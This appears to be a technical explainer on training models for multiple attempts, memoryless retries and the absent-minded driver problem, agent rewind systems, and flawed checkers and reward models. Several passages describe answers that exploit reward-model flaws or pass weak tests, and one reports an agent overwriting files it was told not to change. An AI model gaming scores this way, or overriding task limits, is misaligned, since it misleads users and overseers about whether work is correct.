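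Since this improvement is never negative, it gives some positive weight even to mediocre answers. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) show in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* that this makes training needlessly noisy. Their method, MaxPO, weights each answer by the average best score of the groups of k that include it, minus the average best score of the groups that don't. With the scores 0, 2, 5 and 10 and k = 2, this gives +6 for the 10, −0.67 for the 5, and −2.67 for each of the others. Training for max@2 discourages the 5 because pairs that include it have an average best score of 6.67, compared with 7.33 for pairs without it. Ordinary training would encourage the 5 because it beats the average of the other three answers.

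Walder and Karkhanis illustrate the same shift towards boldness with a model that chooses where to aim on a line. Each attempt's landing point is normally distributed around the aim, with a standard deviation of 0.1. An attempt scores the square of its landing point, or zero if it lands beyond 1. They find that the best aim moves closer to 1 as the number of attempts, k, rises. For a single attempt, the best aim is about 0.86, and 8% of attempts overshoot. For the best of eight, it is about 0.97 by numerical calculation, and more than a third overshoot.

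### What happened to pass@1 and pass@k

Walder and Karkhanis tested their method, PKPO, on two open models, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model for a single try (k = 1) and for several tries (larger k), drawing 16 answers per problem. The tests were competition mathematics (MATH), short programming tasks (HumanEval), and an easy subset of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-1.

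| Model and test | Pass@1 after training for k = 1 | Pass@1 after training for k = 8 | Pass@16 after training for k = 1 | Pass@16 after training for k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, MATH | 22.2% | 20.7% | 42.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama, MATH | 51.2% | 48.6% | 56.8% | 61.9% |
| Gemma, HumanEval | 37.7% | 35.8% | 61.0% | 71.9% |
| Llama, HumanEval | 67.4% | 63.6% | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Gemma, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0% | 26.7% | 8.2% | 44.5% |
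| Llama, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3% | 29.7% | 8.0% | 43.1% |

On mathematics and programming, training for eight tries lowered pass@1 by 1.5 to 4 points and raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 points. On the puzzles, it greatly improved both. Ordinary training had stalled there. Gemma found a correct answer at least once for only 12% of the training puzzles, compared with 84% when the researchers trained it for eight tries. A model that almost never succeeds has little pass@1 to lose, and every problem it starts to solve raises pass@1 too.

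Adding a general bonus for randomness to ordinary training did not have the same effect. With the best of several bonus strengths the researchers tried, Gemma's pass@16 on the puzzles was only 8.9%. The bonus rewards any variety, while training for pass@k rewards only variety that leads to a correct answer.

Zhang and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math, a mathematics model from Alibaba, and tested it on five sets of competition and university problems. Models usually scored best at a given pass@k when trained for that k. On AIME 2024, for example, ordinary training gave the highest pass@1 and training for k = 8 gave the highest pass@8. The pattern also held for the 7-billion-parameter version, and the findings held on two newer tests that the model could not have seen in its original training. Accuracy rose when the researchers sampled more answers per problem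 during training. They recommend sampling at least 2k answers, because exactly k answers provide only one group from which to estimate the weights.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, adjust boldness in a smoother way. In place of the average reward, they maximize

(1/β) log E[exp(βr)]

This value is close to the average reward when β is near zero and approaches the highest reward the model can reach as β grows. The cautious act, which scores 6, has a value of 6 for any β, while the bold act's value starts at 5 and passes 6 at a β of about 0.08.

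For right-or-wrong answers, the formula gives a much gentler weighting than pass@10. At β = 2, the setting Jiang and colleagues recommend, the difference in weight between a correct and a wrong answer is about 3.0 when the success rate is 1%, 0.76 when it is 50% and 0.47 when it is 90%. So the model keeps learning from problems it already solves most of the time, but under many pass@k methods it stops learning from a problem once its accuracy passes a threshold, about 50% with k = 8 and 16 samples per problem.

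They also constructed a case in which caution keeps a model from finding the best action. The model could choose among a hundred actions and initially strongly favoured one worth 0.6, while the best was worth 1. Training settled on the 0.6 action when β was below 4 and found the best one when β was 4 or higher, although very large values slowed training down. Language models start reinforcement learning with similarly strong tendencies from their earlier training.

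Ordinary training can strengthen those habits and make answers less varied. When Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO, a standard method that scores each answer relative to others for the same problem, its average pass@1 on six mathematics tests rose from 9.9% to 11.8%, but its pass@32 fell from 27.9% to 21.0%. Several Qwen models also scored lower than their untrained versions at more than 256 tries. Risk-sensitive training avoided this for some models but not for Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5-7B.

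Takashiro and colleagues compared MaxPO with PKPO on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They evaluated all the models at a temperature of 0.6, so the differences come from training, not temperature. MaxPO's average pass@256 on five mathematics tests was 2.4% higher than PKPO's for Llama and 5.2% higher for Qwen. In training Llama, MaxPO also reduced an approximate measure of noise in the updates by 77%. GRPO remained competitive when the models had only a few tries.

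### When only one try is allowed

The effects of training a model for pass@k remain after the failed programs are discarded. The same model may later have to answer a user who can't wait for ten attempts, or work on a task that has no checker. In those cases, whoever trained it wants a good pass@1.

Barakat and colleagues point out that it is puzzling for pass@k training to lower pass@1. On any one problem, the gradients for pass@k and pass@1 point in the same direction, so a small enough step that raises one also raises the other. They explain the loss by the fact that all problems share the same parameters, so a change that helps the model solve one problem can make it worse at another. They call this prompt interference. Training for pass@k puts most of its weight on hard problems, so it can lower pass@1 if the changes that help with hard problems harm performance on easy ones.

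Suppose 90% of problems are easy, with a success rate of 90%, and 10% are hard, with a success rate of 5%. One unit of training on easy problems raises success on them by 1 percentage point and lowers success on hard ones by 1 point. One unit of training on hard problems raises success on them by 2 points and lowers success on easy ones by 1 point.

Ordinary training puts 0.9 units on the easy problems and 0.1 on the hard ones. Success rises by 0.8 points on easy problems and falls by 0.7 on hard ones, so pass@1 rises by 0.65 points. Training for pass@10 gives the easy problems almost no weight and the hard ones a weight of 6.3, which comes to 0.63 units. Success rises by 1.26 points on hard problems and falls by 0.63 on easy ones, so pass@1 falls by 0.44 points. Pass@10 still rises by about 0.8 points, because ten tries are almost certain to solve an easy problem anyway. With these numbers,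 training for k = 2 would still raise pass@1 very slightly, but training for k = 3 would lower it.

Barakat and colleagues looked for this conflict in two models that DeepSeek had trained to reason, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen. In the Qwen model, 29 hard problems outweighed 627 easy ones, so the pass@k gradient opposed the pass@1 gradient. This shows that the mechanism can operate in real models, but it is hard to know how common the conflict is because the researchers left out all problems of medium difficulty and measured gradients only in the final hidden layer.

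In a more direct experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 on 2,000 problems and tested it on 500 others, repeating the procedure five times. After 500 steps, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5% and pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The gradients for pass@8 and pass@1 pointed in slightly similar directions at the start, but they conflicted by step 125 and conflicted more at the end. Walder and Karkhanis measured a shortfall relative to ordinary training, whereas here the model became worse at single tries than it was before this training.

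Other results show that the loss can be avoided. Jiang and colleagues ran several methods on the same training problems, including pass@k methods by Sadegh Mahdavi and colleagues and by Zhipeng Chen and colleagues. The table gives averages over six mathematics tests.

| Training method | Pass@1, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Pass@32, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Pass@1, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Pass@32, Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
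| None | 6.7% | 30.5% | 4.9% | 28.7% |
| GRPO | 21.4% | 37.5% | 26.6% | 45.3% |
| PKPO | 16.7% | 36.6% | not reported | not reported |
| Mahdavi | 20.4% | 42.3% | 26.2% | 51.0% |
| Zhipeng Chen | 20.9% | 41.2% | 26.3% | 49.8% |
| Risk-sensitive | 21.3% | 42.0% | 28.6% | 48.3% |

Risk-sensitive training left pass@1 almost unchanged in the smaller model and raised it by 2 points in the larger one. Mahdavi's and Zhipeng Chen's methods raised pass@32 more in the larger model and lowered pass@1 by less than half a point. PKPO did badly on both measures. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to its lack of negative weights, which made the model's answers less varied, and Takashiro and colleagues trace PKPO's noise to the same feature. Some of PKPO's loss in pass@1 is therefore probably due to a poor estimator rather than to risk-taking.

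Risk-sensitive training made the model slightly less reliable on easy problems. Compared with GRPO, it moved 3% of problems from always solved to usually solved, and 1% the other way. But it moved 8% from never solved to sometimes solved, and only 3% the other way. The model also produced more distinct final answers.

These results fit the theory of Barakat and colleagues, in which pass@1 falls only if training on hard problems hurts performance on easy ones enough. If training on hard problems also helps with easy ones, pass@k and pass@1 do not conflict for any k. So two sets of problems with the same average pass@1 can respond differently to the same training. All of these experiments used models with at most 9 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics, so they give little evidence of how large the effect is in the biggest models.

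Walder and Karkhanis also tried changing k during training. They trained a model for k = 8 during the first 1,500 steps and for k = 1 after that. It ended with a higher pass@k than ordinary training for every k above 1, without any loss of pass@1. A player with one reload similarly gambles first and takes the sure 6 on the last try. Training is a good time to take risks because failed attempts never reach a user.

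If training for retries still lowers single-try accuracy, the best choice depends on how often the model can retry. Suppose a service can check answers and make up to 16 attempts for some requests, but must send its first answer for the rest. On HumanEval, training Gemma for k = 8 instead of k = 1 lowers its single-try score by 2 points and raises its 16-try score by 10.9. The k = 8 model therefore solves more requests overall if at least 15% of them allow 16 tries. For Llama, which loses 3.8 points and gains 6.5, the share has to be at least 37%.

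## A model that cannot remember its earlier attempts

When a user regenerates a reply, the model's input does not include the rejected reply or indicate which attempt this is. The model therefore has to use the same policy for every attempt, and cannot follow a strategy of giving its best guess first and a different answer second.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the user has two tries and will recognize the right one. Answer A is right with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4. A model that remembers its first try can give A and then B, so it always succeeds. A model without memory that always gives A succeeds only 60% of the time, because its second try repeats the first. It does better by choosing at random. If it gives A with probability x on each try, it succeeds with probability

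0.6 × [1 − (1 − x)²] + 0.4 × [1 − x²]

The first bracket is the chance that at least one try gives A, and the second is the chance that at least one gives B. The total is highest at x = 0.6, where the model succeeds 76% of the time. Randomness helps here because nothing else can make the second try differ from the first. It wouldn't help if the model had only one try, or if it could remember its first try.

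### The absent-minded driver

Game theorists say that people have imperfect recall if they forget something they once knew. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the example of a driver heading home on a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. The second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he ends up at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and he won't remember whether he has already passed one.

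If the driver always exits, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is p² + 4p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

The driver may want to change his plan once he is on the road. If he cannot randomize, he plans always to continue, which is worth 1. But when he reaches an exit, it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting now is worth 2 on average. He wants to change his plan even though he has learned nothing unexpected. Randomizing doesn't remove the problem. A driver who continues two times in three should think there is a 60% chance that he is at the first exit. If he now chooses a new probability of continuing for this exit and any later one, he will want to continue only one time in three. The only policy he would never want to revise in this way is to exit with probability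 5/9. That policy is worth about 1.19, less than the 1.25 he would get by tossing a coin at each exit.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) deny that there is any paradox. They argue that the driver can decide only what to do at the exit where he is, so he should take his behavior at the other exit as given. If he expects to follow the plan there, exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 if he is at the first exit and 1 if he is at the second, for an average of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved that every optimal plan passes this test.

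The plan for the two answers also passes the test. An attempt makes a difference only if its answer is right and the other attempt's answer is wrong. If the other attempt follows the plan, giving A makes a difference with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and giving B with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The two answers are equally useful, so the model may as well choose at random as planned. Always giving A fails the test, because a second A adds nothing, while a B would add 0.4 to the chance that at least one attempt is right.

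Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the general reason in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*. The value of changing one's action once, with all other behavior held fixed, equals a partial derivative of the whole plan's value. They credit this result to Piccione and Rubinstein and to Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. At the best plan, no small shift of probability between A and B raises the plan's value, so the derivatives for A and B must be equal.

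A bad plan can also pass the test, because the test detects only small improvements. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, someone moves left or right twice and forgets the first move before making the second. Moving right both times is best, but moving left both times also passes, since changing either move alone does not help. In general, finding the best plan is NP-hard. It is easier for independent retries of a single reply, because each equal increase in an answer's probability raises the chance of success by less than the one before. A policy that no small change can improve is therefore the best one.

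In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein doubt that the driver controls only his current action. They ask why he should treat a change of mind as a one-off when he will face identical circumstances later. They imagine a program that works out the driver's policy at each intersection and then lets him replace it with a fixed rule for the rest of the trip. Suppose the policy is to continue with probability 2/3, and the fixed rule is to continue with probability 1/3. At an intersection, the fixed rule looks better, with an expected payoff of 1.8 against 1.6. But a driver who accepts such offers will always accept at the first intersection, so he averages 1 per trip instead of 4/3.

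Language models can make choices that affect only one attempt and choices that affect many. The random draw that produces one reply has no effect on the draw for the next, just as Aumann and colleagues assume that the driver's choice at one intersection has no effect on his choice at another. An agent that rewrites its own standing instructions also changes all its later attempts, so it should judge the change by its effect on the whole series.

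### Retrying until an answer works

Now suppose the user keeps regenerating until the right answer appears. Let q be the probability that a given answer is right and x the probability that the model gives it on each try. If that answer is right, the search takes 1/x tries on average. Over all possible answers, the average is

sum of q/x

Suppose an answer has probability q of being right and the model gives it with probability x. Raising x slightly shortens the average search at a rate of q/x². Under the best policy this rate is the same for every answer, since otherwise moving probability from one answer to another would shorten the search further. The model should therefore give each answer with probability proportional to the square root of its probability of being right.

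*Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) applies the same rule to security screening. According to the abstract, quoted in *More Research on the Effectiveness of Terrorist Profiling* (2010), screening people in proportion to their prior probability is no more efficient than screening at random, because screeners waste effort checking the same innocent people repeatedly. The formula for the average search gives the same result. If x equals q, every term in the sum is 1, so the search takes on average as many tries as there are answers, and sampling all answers equally often takes just as long.

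The table applies this to two questions. The first has two answers, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The second has one answer with probability 0.5 and fifty with probability 0.01 each.

| Policy | Average tries, 2 answers | Average tries, 51 answers | Right first time, 2 answers | Right first time, 51 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the likeliest answer | may never end | may never end | 90% | 50% |
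| In proportion to probability | 2 | 51 | 82% | 25.5% |
| In proportion to square root | 1.6 | 32.6 | 70% | 7.1% |
| All answers equally often | 2 | 51 | 50% | 2.0% |
| With memory, likeliest first | 1.1 | 13.8 | 90% | 50% |

Without memory, the fastest way to search often gives a wrong answer on the first try. A model with memory can give its most likely answer first and still find the right one sooner. It also causes less lasting harm. If one try in a hundred causes a lasting harm, a hundred searches through the 51 answers cause about 14 harms with memory. Without memory, they cause about 33 with the square-root rule and 51 with proportional sampling.

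The square-root rule again looks right from within a single attempt, although the probabilities change. Searches last longer when the unlikely answer is right, so they contain more attempts. In the question with two answers, the average search has 1.6 tries, of which 0.4 come from searches in which B is right. A model making one of these attempts should therefore assign B a 25% chance, not 10%. Answering B now saves four further tries on average if B is right, and answering A saves one and a third if A is right. Both choices save one try on average (0.25 × 4 and 0.75 × 1.33).

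If the model instead chose a policy for the current attempt and all later ones, it would make the driver's mistake. Because of the 25%, it would want to give B more often than it would under the square-root rule. The only policy it would never want to revise gives answers in proportion to the cube roots of their probabilities, and takes 1.64 tries on average.

A model is calibrated if it gives each answer as often as that answer is right. Applying temperature 2 to whole answers takes the square root of each answer's probability and rescales the results so they sum to 1, so for a calibrated model it is the same as the square-root rule. This assumes that exactly one answer is right, that the user recognizes it, and that different wordings of an answer count as one.

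Real samplers apply the temperature to each token, which can give a different result. Suppose a model gives half its probability to one answer and spreads the other half evenly over a hundred answers that all begin with the same different word. The first answer should come up 9% of the time under the square-root rule. Applying temperature 2 to each token leaves the two opening words equally likely, so the first answer still comes up 50% of the time.

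If the user stops after n tries, the best temperature depends on n. Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B. An attempt that gives A matters only if A is right and the other n − 1 attempts all give B. Setting the chance of this equal to the corresponding chance for B gives a temperature of n − 1. If A has a 90% chance of being right and B has a 10% chance, the model should give A 90% of the time for two tries, 75% for three and 56% for ten. It then succeeds 91%, 94% and 99.9% of the time.

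### Parallel tries that can do lasting harm

In the earlier example of the bold act worth 10 or 0, each further parallel try added less benefit but the same harm. In general, if a bold try wins a prize R with probability p and, win or lose, causes a lasting loss H with probability q, the nth parallel try adds

p(1 − p)^(n−1) × R − qH

If each try has a probability p = 0.1 of success, the prize R is 10 and the expected harm qH is 0.1 per try, the 22nd try is the last one worth making. A prize ten times as large raises the limit to only 44 tries.

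Now suppose each run chooses between the bold act, worth 10 or 0, and the sure 6, with the same expected lasting harm of 0.5 per bold try. With eight runs, someone who could assign the roles would make two or three of them bold and the rest cautious, for a value of 8 either way. Identical runs that cannot communicate cannot divide the roles, so each must be bold with the same probability.

| Parallel runs | Best chance of being bold, no lasting harm | Best chance of being bold, with lasting harm | Average number of bold runs, with lasting harm |
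|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 80% | 60% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 93% | 66% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 97% | 36% | 2.9 |
| 16 | 99% | 18% | 2.8 |
| 100 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 2.8 |

If runs can't do lasting harm, each run should be bolder the more runs there are. If they can, this holds only up to a few runs. Beyond that, each run should be more cautious as the batch grows, because only about three bold runs are worth making in a batch of any size. With eight runs, the best random policy is worth 7.74, about 0.26 less than if the runs could be assigned roles.

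### Not knowing how many tries there will be

A model usually doesn't know how many replies the user will ask for. Suppose half the users take the first reply and the other half get two tries, and A and B again have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The best policy for one try is to give A every time, and the best for two tries is to give A 60% of the time. If the model can't tell which kind of user it has, it should give A 70% of the time.

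To reach the same conclusion during an attempt, the model has to count attempts instead of users. Users with two tries produce two thirds of all attempts, so the chance that this attempt is the user's only one is 1/3. With that figure, A and B again look equally good when the model gives A 70% of the time. A model that used 1/2, the share of users with one try, would give A 80% of the time.

Piccione and Rubinstein show how the second way of counting can lose money. In their example, a decision comes up once or twice with equal chance, and the decision maker cannot tell the occasions apart. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that this is the only occasion will accept a bet that wins $1.10 if it is and loses $1 if it isn't. Taking the bet every time the decision comes up wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 the other half, an average loss of 45 cents. Decision theorists call a set of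 bets that exploits someone's beliefs this way a Dutch book. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) lists Oesterheld and Conitzer among those who have studied which combinations of beliefs and decision rules avoid Dutch books. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) pairs counting by attempts with causal decision theory, in which the current choice does not affect behavior on other occasions, and this combination gives 70% here.

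Uncertainty about n makes caution more attractive in the example with bold and cautious acts. Suppose half of all requests get one run and half get eight, instead of all getting eight. The best probability of choosing the bold act then falls from 97% to 65% if there is no lasting harm, and from 36% to 28% if there is.

### Rewinding the work but keeping the lesson

Some agents can rewind their work and keep a note about what went wrong. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves checkpoints of an agent's context and workspace files as the agent works. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note. The system restores the context and files from that checkpoint and adds the note to the context. It can't undo network requests or calls to outside services.

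The researchers tested the system on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering tasks with between 5 and 12 requirements each. When an agent submits its work, a program reports the first requirement the work does not meet. A run fails after five submissions in a row miss the same requirement. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| After a failed submission, the agent | Tasks solved |
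|---|---|
| Continues from where it is | 62.2% |
| Starts over with notes from earlier attempts | 78.0% |
| Can rewind files and context, and keeps a note | 87.8% |
| Can rewind files and context, but keeps no note | 51.2% |
| Can rewind only the context, and keeps a note | 43.9% |
| Can rewind only the files, and keeps a note | 65.9% |

Rewinding without a note was worse than not rewinding. The researchers ran GPT-5.4 at temperature 0, so an agent that returned to an earlier state with no memory of its failure was likely to make the same choice again, like the model that always gives A. Some randomness remained, since repeated runs of the same task sometimes ended differently. Leaving a note without restoring the files was even worse, because the damage from the failed attempt was still there.

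Another option is to prevent mistakes rather than undo them. When a separate model reviewed every action and blocked those it judged unsafe, GPT-5.4 solved only 34.1% of the tasks.

One task required the agent to repair an astronomy library and catalog a set of images without changing six deliberately damaged files. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini ran the catalog program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files. An agent that continued from there could not recreate the originals exactly. An agent that started over recovered the files each time but lost its finished repairs, and failed in 26 attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the point just before it ran the program, kept the repairs and a note about the setting, and completed the task.

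MettleBench suits this method well because its tasks involve many operations that ordinary tools cannot undo. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 tasks, where AgentRewind solved 83.1%, compared with 78.7% for an agent that continued and 70.8% for one that started over with notes.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent less control over when to rewind. The agent can request a rewind, but separate calls to the same model review its requests. They also review the work at intervals, in case the agent hasn't noticed a problem. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, DeepSeek-V3 solved 67.9% of the tasks without any recovery method. Rewinding alone raised this to 69.4%, notes alone to 70.5%, and both together to 76.8%. The combined gain of 8.9 points is more than twice the sum of the separate gains.

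Across three benchmarks, the system's average success rate was 3.0 to 6.6 points higher than the best alternative's, depending on the model. It came first in eight of nine comparisons. The exception was Qwen3.8-27B on GAIA, a test of general assistants, where a method that keeps notes without rewinding scored 2 points higher. The researchers attribute this partly to the 24-step limit, which left little room to try again after a rewind.

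Notes can also mislead. If an agent found a key and then rewound to an earlier point, a note that it has the key is false. Yu and colleagues therefore keep the agent's current state out of the notes and record earlier progress only as history. They also warn against drawing too broad a lesson from one failure. Suppose A is the right method with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, but even the right method works only 80% of the time. After A fails once, it still has a 64% chance of being the right method. With two tries, an agent that tries A twice succeeds 86% of the time, while one that switches to B because its note rules out A succeeds 80% of the time.

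## Keeping the best-scored answer when the scorer makes mistakes

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of a model's k attempts is correct, so it describes what users get only if something reliably picks out the correct attempt. Many checkers make false acceptances, which means they accept a wrong answer because they don't detect its fault. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a program that should have returned the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the tests contained only whole numbers.

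Suppose an answer is correct with probability p. The checker accepts every correct answer, and it accepts a wrong one with probability f. If the user keeps sampling until the checker accepts something, the chance that the accepted answer is wrong is

(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

If the scorer passes every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones (f = 5%), a cautious approach that is right on 60% of attempts produces passing answers that are wrong 3% of the time, compared with 49% for a bold approach that is right on 5% of attempts. Out of 1,000 bold attempts, the 50 correct answers pass, but so do about 48 of the 950 wrong ones.

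Let a correct cautious answer be worth 6, a correct bold one 10, and a false acceptance −20.

| | Cautious (p = 60%) | Bold (p = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Value with a perfect checker | 6 | 10 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong, f = 5% | 3.2% | 48.7% |
| Value with f = 5% | 5.2 | −4.6 |

Free retries favor the bold approach only if the checker is very good. With these values, f has to be below about 0.8%, or one wrong answer in 120. Above 2.6%, the bold approach is not worth trying at all. The loss here comes from the answer the user keeps, not from harm an attempt can do before anyone accepts or rejects it.

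Checkers also reject some correct answers. According to *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025), checkers for mathematics tests often recognize only some valid answers. If a checker never accepts wrong answers, these rejections only increase the number of tries needed. If it sometimes does, they also increase the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the checker in the example rejected a fifth of the correct bold answers, 54% of the answers it accepted would be wrong.

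### Why more tries can make things worse

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance that the user ends up with a correct answer after at most N tries at a task:

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here a is the chance that one try is correct and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all. More tries raise the second factor towards 1 but leave the first, a/s, unchanged. For the bold approach, a/s is 51%, so even with unlimited tries it succeeds less often than a single unchecked cautious answer.

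The checker's mistakes matter less with few tries. Iyengar proves that false acceptances lower the chance of success by at most N times the average f. With five tries and an average f of 1%, the loss is at most 5 percentage points.

If the model cannot solve a task, p is zero and every accepted answer is wrong, so each retry only gives the checker another chance to accept a wrong answer. If the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers (f = 5%), the chance of at least one false acceptance is 40% after ten tries and 99.4% after a hundred.

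When all tasks are of one kind, the share of accepted answers that are wrong stays the same from try to try, so either every further try is worth making or none is. But a service usually handles a mixture of tasks. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of success per try on 80% of tasks and can never solve the other 20%. A correct answer is worth 1, a false acceptance is worth −4, and f is 5%.

| Tries allowed | Correct answer | False acceptance | Nothing accepted | Average value |
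|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 2.6% | 49.4% | 0.38 |
| 3 | 73.2% | 5.3% | 21.5% | 0.52 |
| 10 | 77.4% | 10.6% | 12.0% | 0.35 |
| 100 | 77.4% | 22.5% | 0.1% | −0.12 |

Three tries is the best limit, even though the tries are free. After three rejections, there is an 80% chance that the model cannot solve the task. A fourth try then has a 12% chance of gaining 1 and a 4.4% chance of losing 4.

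Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern with real programs. They drew 200 programs for each HumanEval task from models in the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. They accepted a program if it passed HumanEval's own tests, and counted it as correct if it passed the much larger HumanEval+ test suite. They valued a correct program at 1 and a false acceptance at 0, −1, −2, −4 or −8, then shuffled the order of the samples 1,000 times to estimate the average value for each number of tries.

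With a penalty of 4 for each false acceptance, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models, and with a high enough penalty it was best not to try at all. The share of false acceptances rose with the number of tries because the models solved the easy tasks early. It rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference. They also had no data on how much harm a false acceptance does in practice, so their results don't give a limit for any particular service.

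In a wider comparison on HumanEval+ and a similar benchmark, MBPP+, programs that passed the basic tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Some models could not match a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o even with unlimited tries.

Real tests can contain many nearly unsolvable problems. Llama 3 8B solves an average problem in Iyengar's sample from MATH 27% of the time. Ten tries solve only 61% of the problems, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96%.

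False acceptances can also get into training data. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the formula for the share of accepted answers that are wrong and warns that sampling heavily on hard problems lets more wrong answers through. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries and the scorer accepts 5% of wrong answers (f = 5%), 98% of the accepted solutions are wrong. Training for pass@k could make this worse because it gives extra weight to answers that rarely pass. If the model cannot solve a problem but its wrong answers pass 5% of the time, training for k = 10 would give each accepted wrong answer 6.3 times its usual weight.

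### When the checker gives a score

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The score often comes from a reward model, a model trained to predict which answers people would prefer. The highest-scoring answer may be very good, or the reward model may have overrated it. Overoptimization occurs when selecting more strongly for high scores makes the answers worse.

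Suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct and get a high score. One in a thousand is wrong but exploits a flaw in the reward model and gets an even higher score. The rest are wrong and score low. Best-of-n succeeds if the sample contains at least one correct answer and none that exploit the flaw. The chance of success is 30% with one answer, peaks at 98% with 16, then falls to 90% with a hundred and 37% with a thousand.

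Early measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model instead and trained other reward models to imitate it. As they optimized harder for an imitation's score, with either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, the gold score first rose and then fell.

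Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n can fail in this way and give a limit on how far its answers fall short of the best available. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is

C/n + ε√n

When there is only one correct answer, C is 1/p. The quantity ε is the reward model's typical error on the model's own answers. The first term falls as n rises, because the sample is more likely to contain the correct answer. The second term rises with n, because a larger sample contains more unusual answers, which the reward model may badly overrate.

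The best n is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so halving the reward model's error ε multiplies the best n by only about 1.6. At that n, the limit on the shortfall is proportional to the cube root of Cε². For the same ε, this limit is 2.3 times as large for an answer with a 5% chance as for one with a 60% chance, so the guarantee is weaker for bold approaches. These are worst-case results, and best-of-n often does better.

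Huang and colleagues gave Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini 8,192 attempts at each problem in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Choosing the answer with the highest score from OASST, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single attempt. With ArmoRM, which has 7 billion parameters, the same method raised it by 13.1%.

The amount of data used to train a reward model also limits how many answers are worth sampling. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the true quality of each answer as a draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that selection can improve on the average answer by at most

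σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2qM)})

M is the number of pairwise comparisons in the training data, and q is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. K measures how far selection moves the answers away from the model's usual ones. For best-of-n, K is conventionally log n − (n − 1)/n. This resembles the formula for the best of n normal draws, but limited data now caps the gain. The best choice of n grows roughly in proportion to qM.

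To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to make up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. The highest gold score that best-of-n reached rose roughly in line with √(log M), though log M fitted almost as well for the smallest models. More data therefore helps slowly. With q = 1, increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the theoretical ceiling by only 37%. Because a model supplied the gold scores, the experiment does not show how well the reward models would predict human judgments.

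### Better checkers

The most direct remedy is to lower f. If the checker in the first example accepted 0.5% of wrong answers instead of 5%, only 9% of the accepted bold answers would be wrong. The bold approach would then be worth 7.4 and the cautious one 5.9.

Bold approaches need stricter checks. To keep the share of wrong answers at 3% when p falls from 60% to 5%, f has to fall from 5% to less than 0.2%. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of discovery with AI, likewise concludes that developers should spend more on checking when correct candidates are rarer.

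Better checkers have improved results on real software. In *SWE-World* (2026), an AI agent solved 55.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt. It solved 68.2% when a model that predicts a detailed test report chose among eight attempts. With two older checkers, also choosing among eight, it solved only 59.4% and 59.6%.

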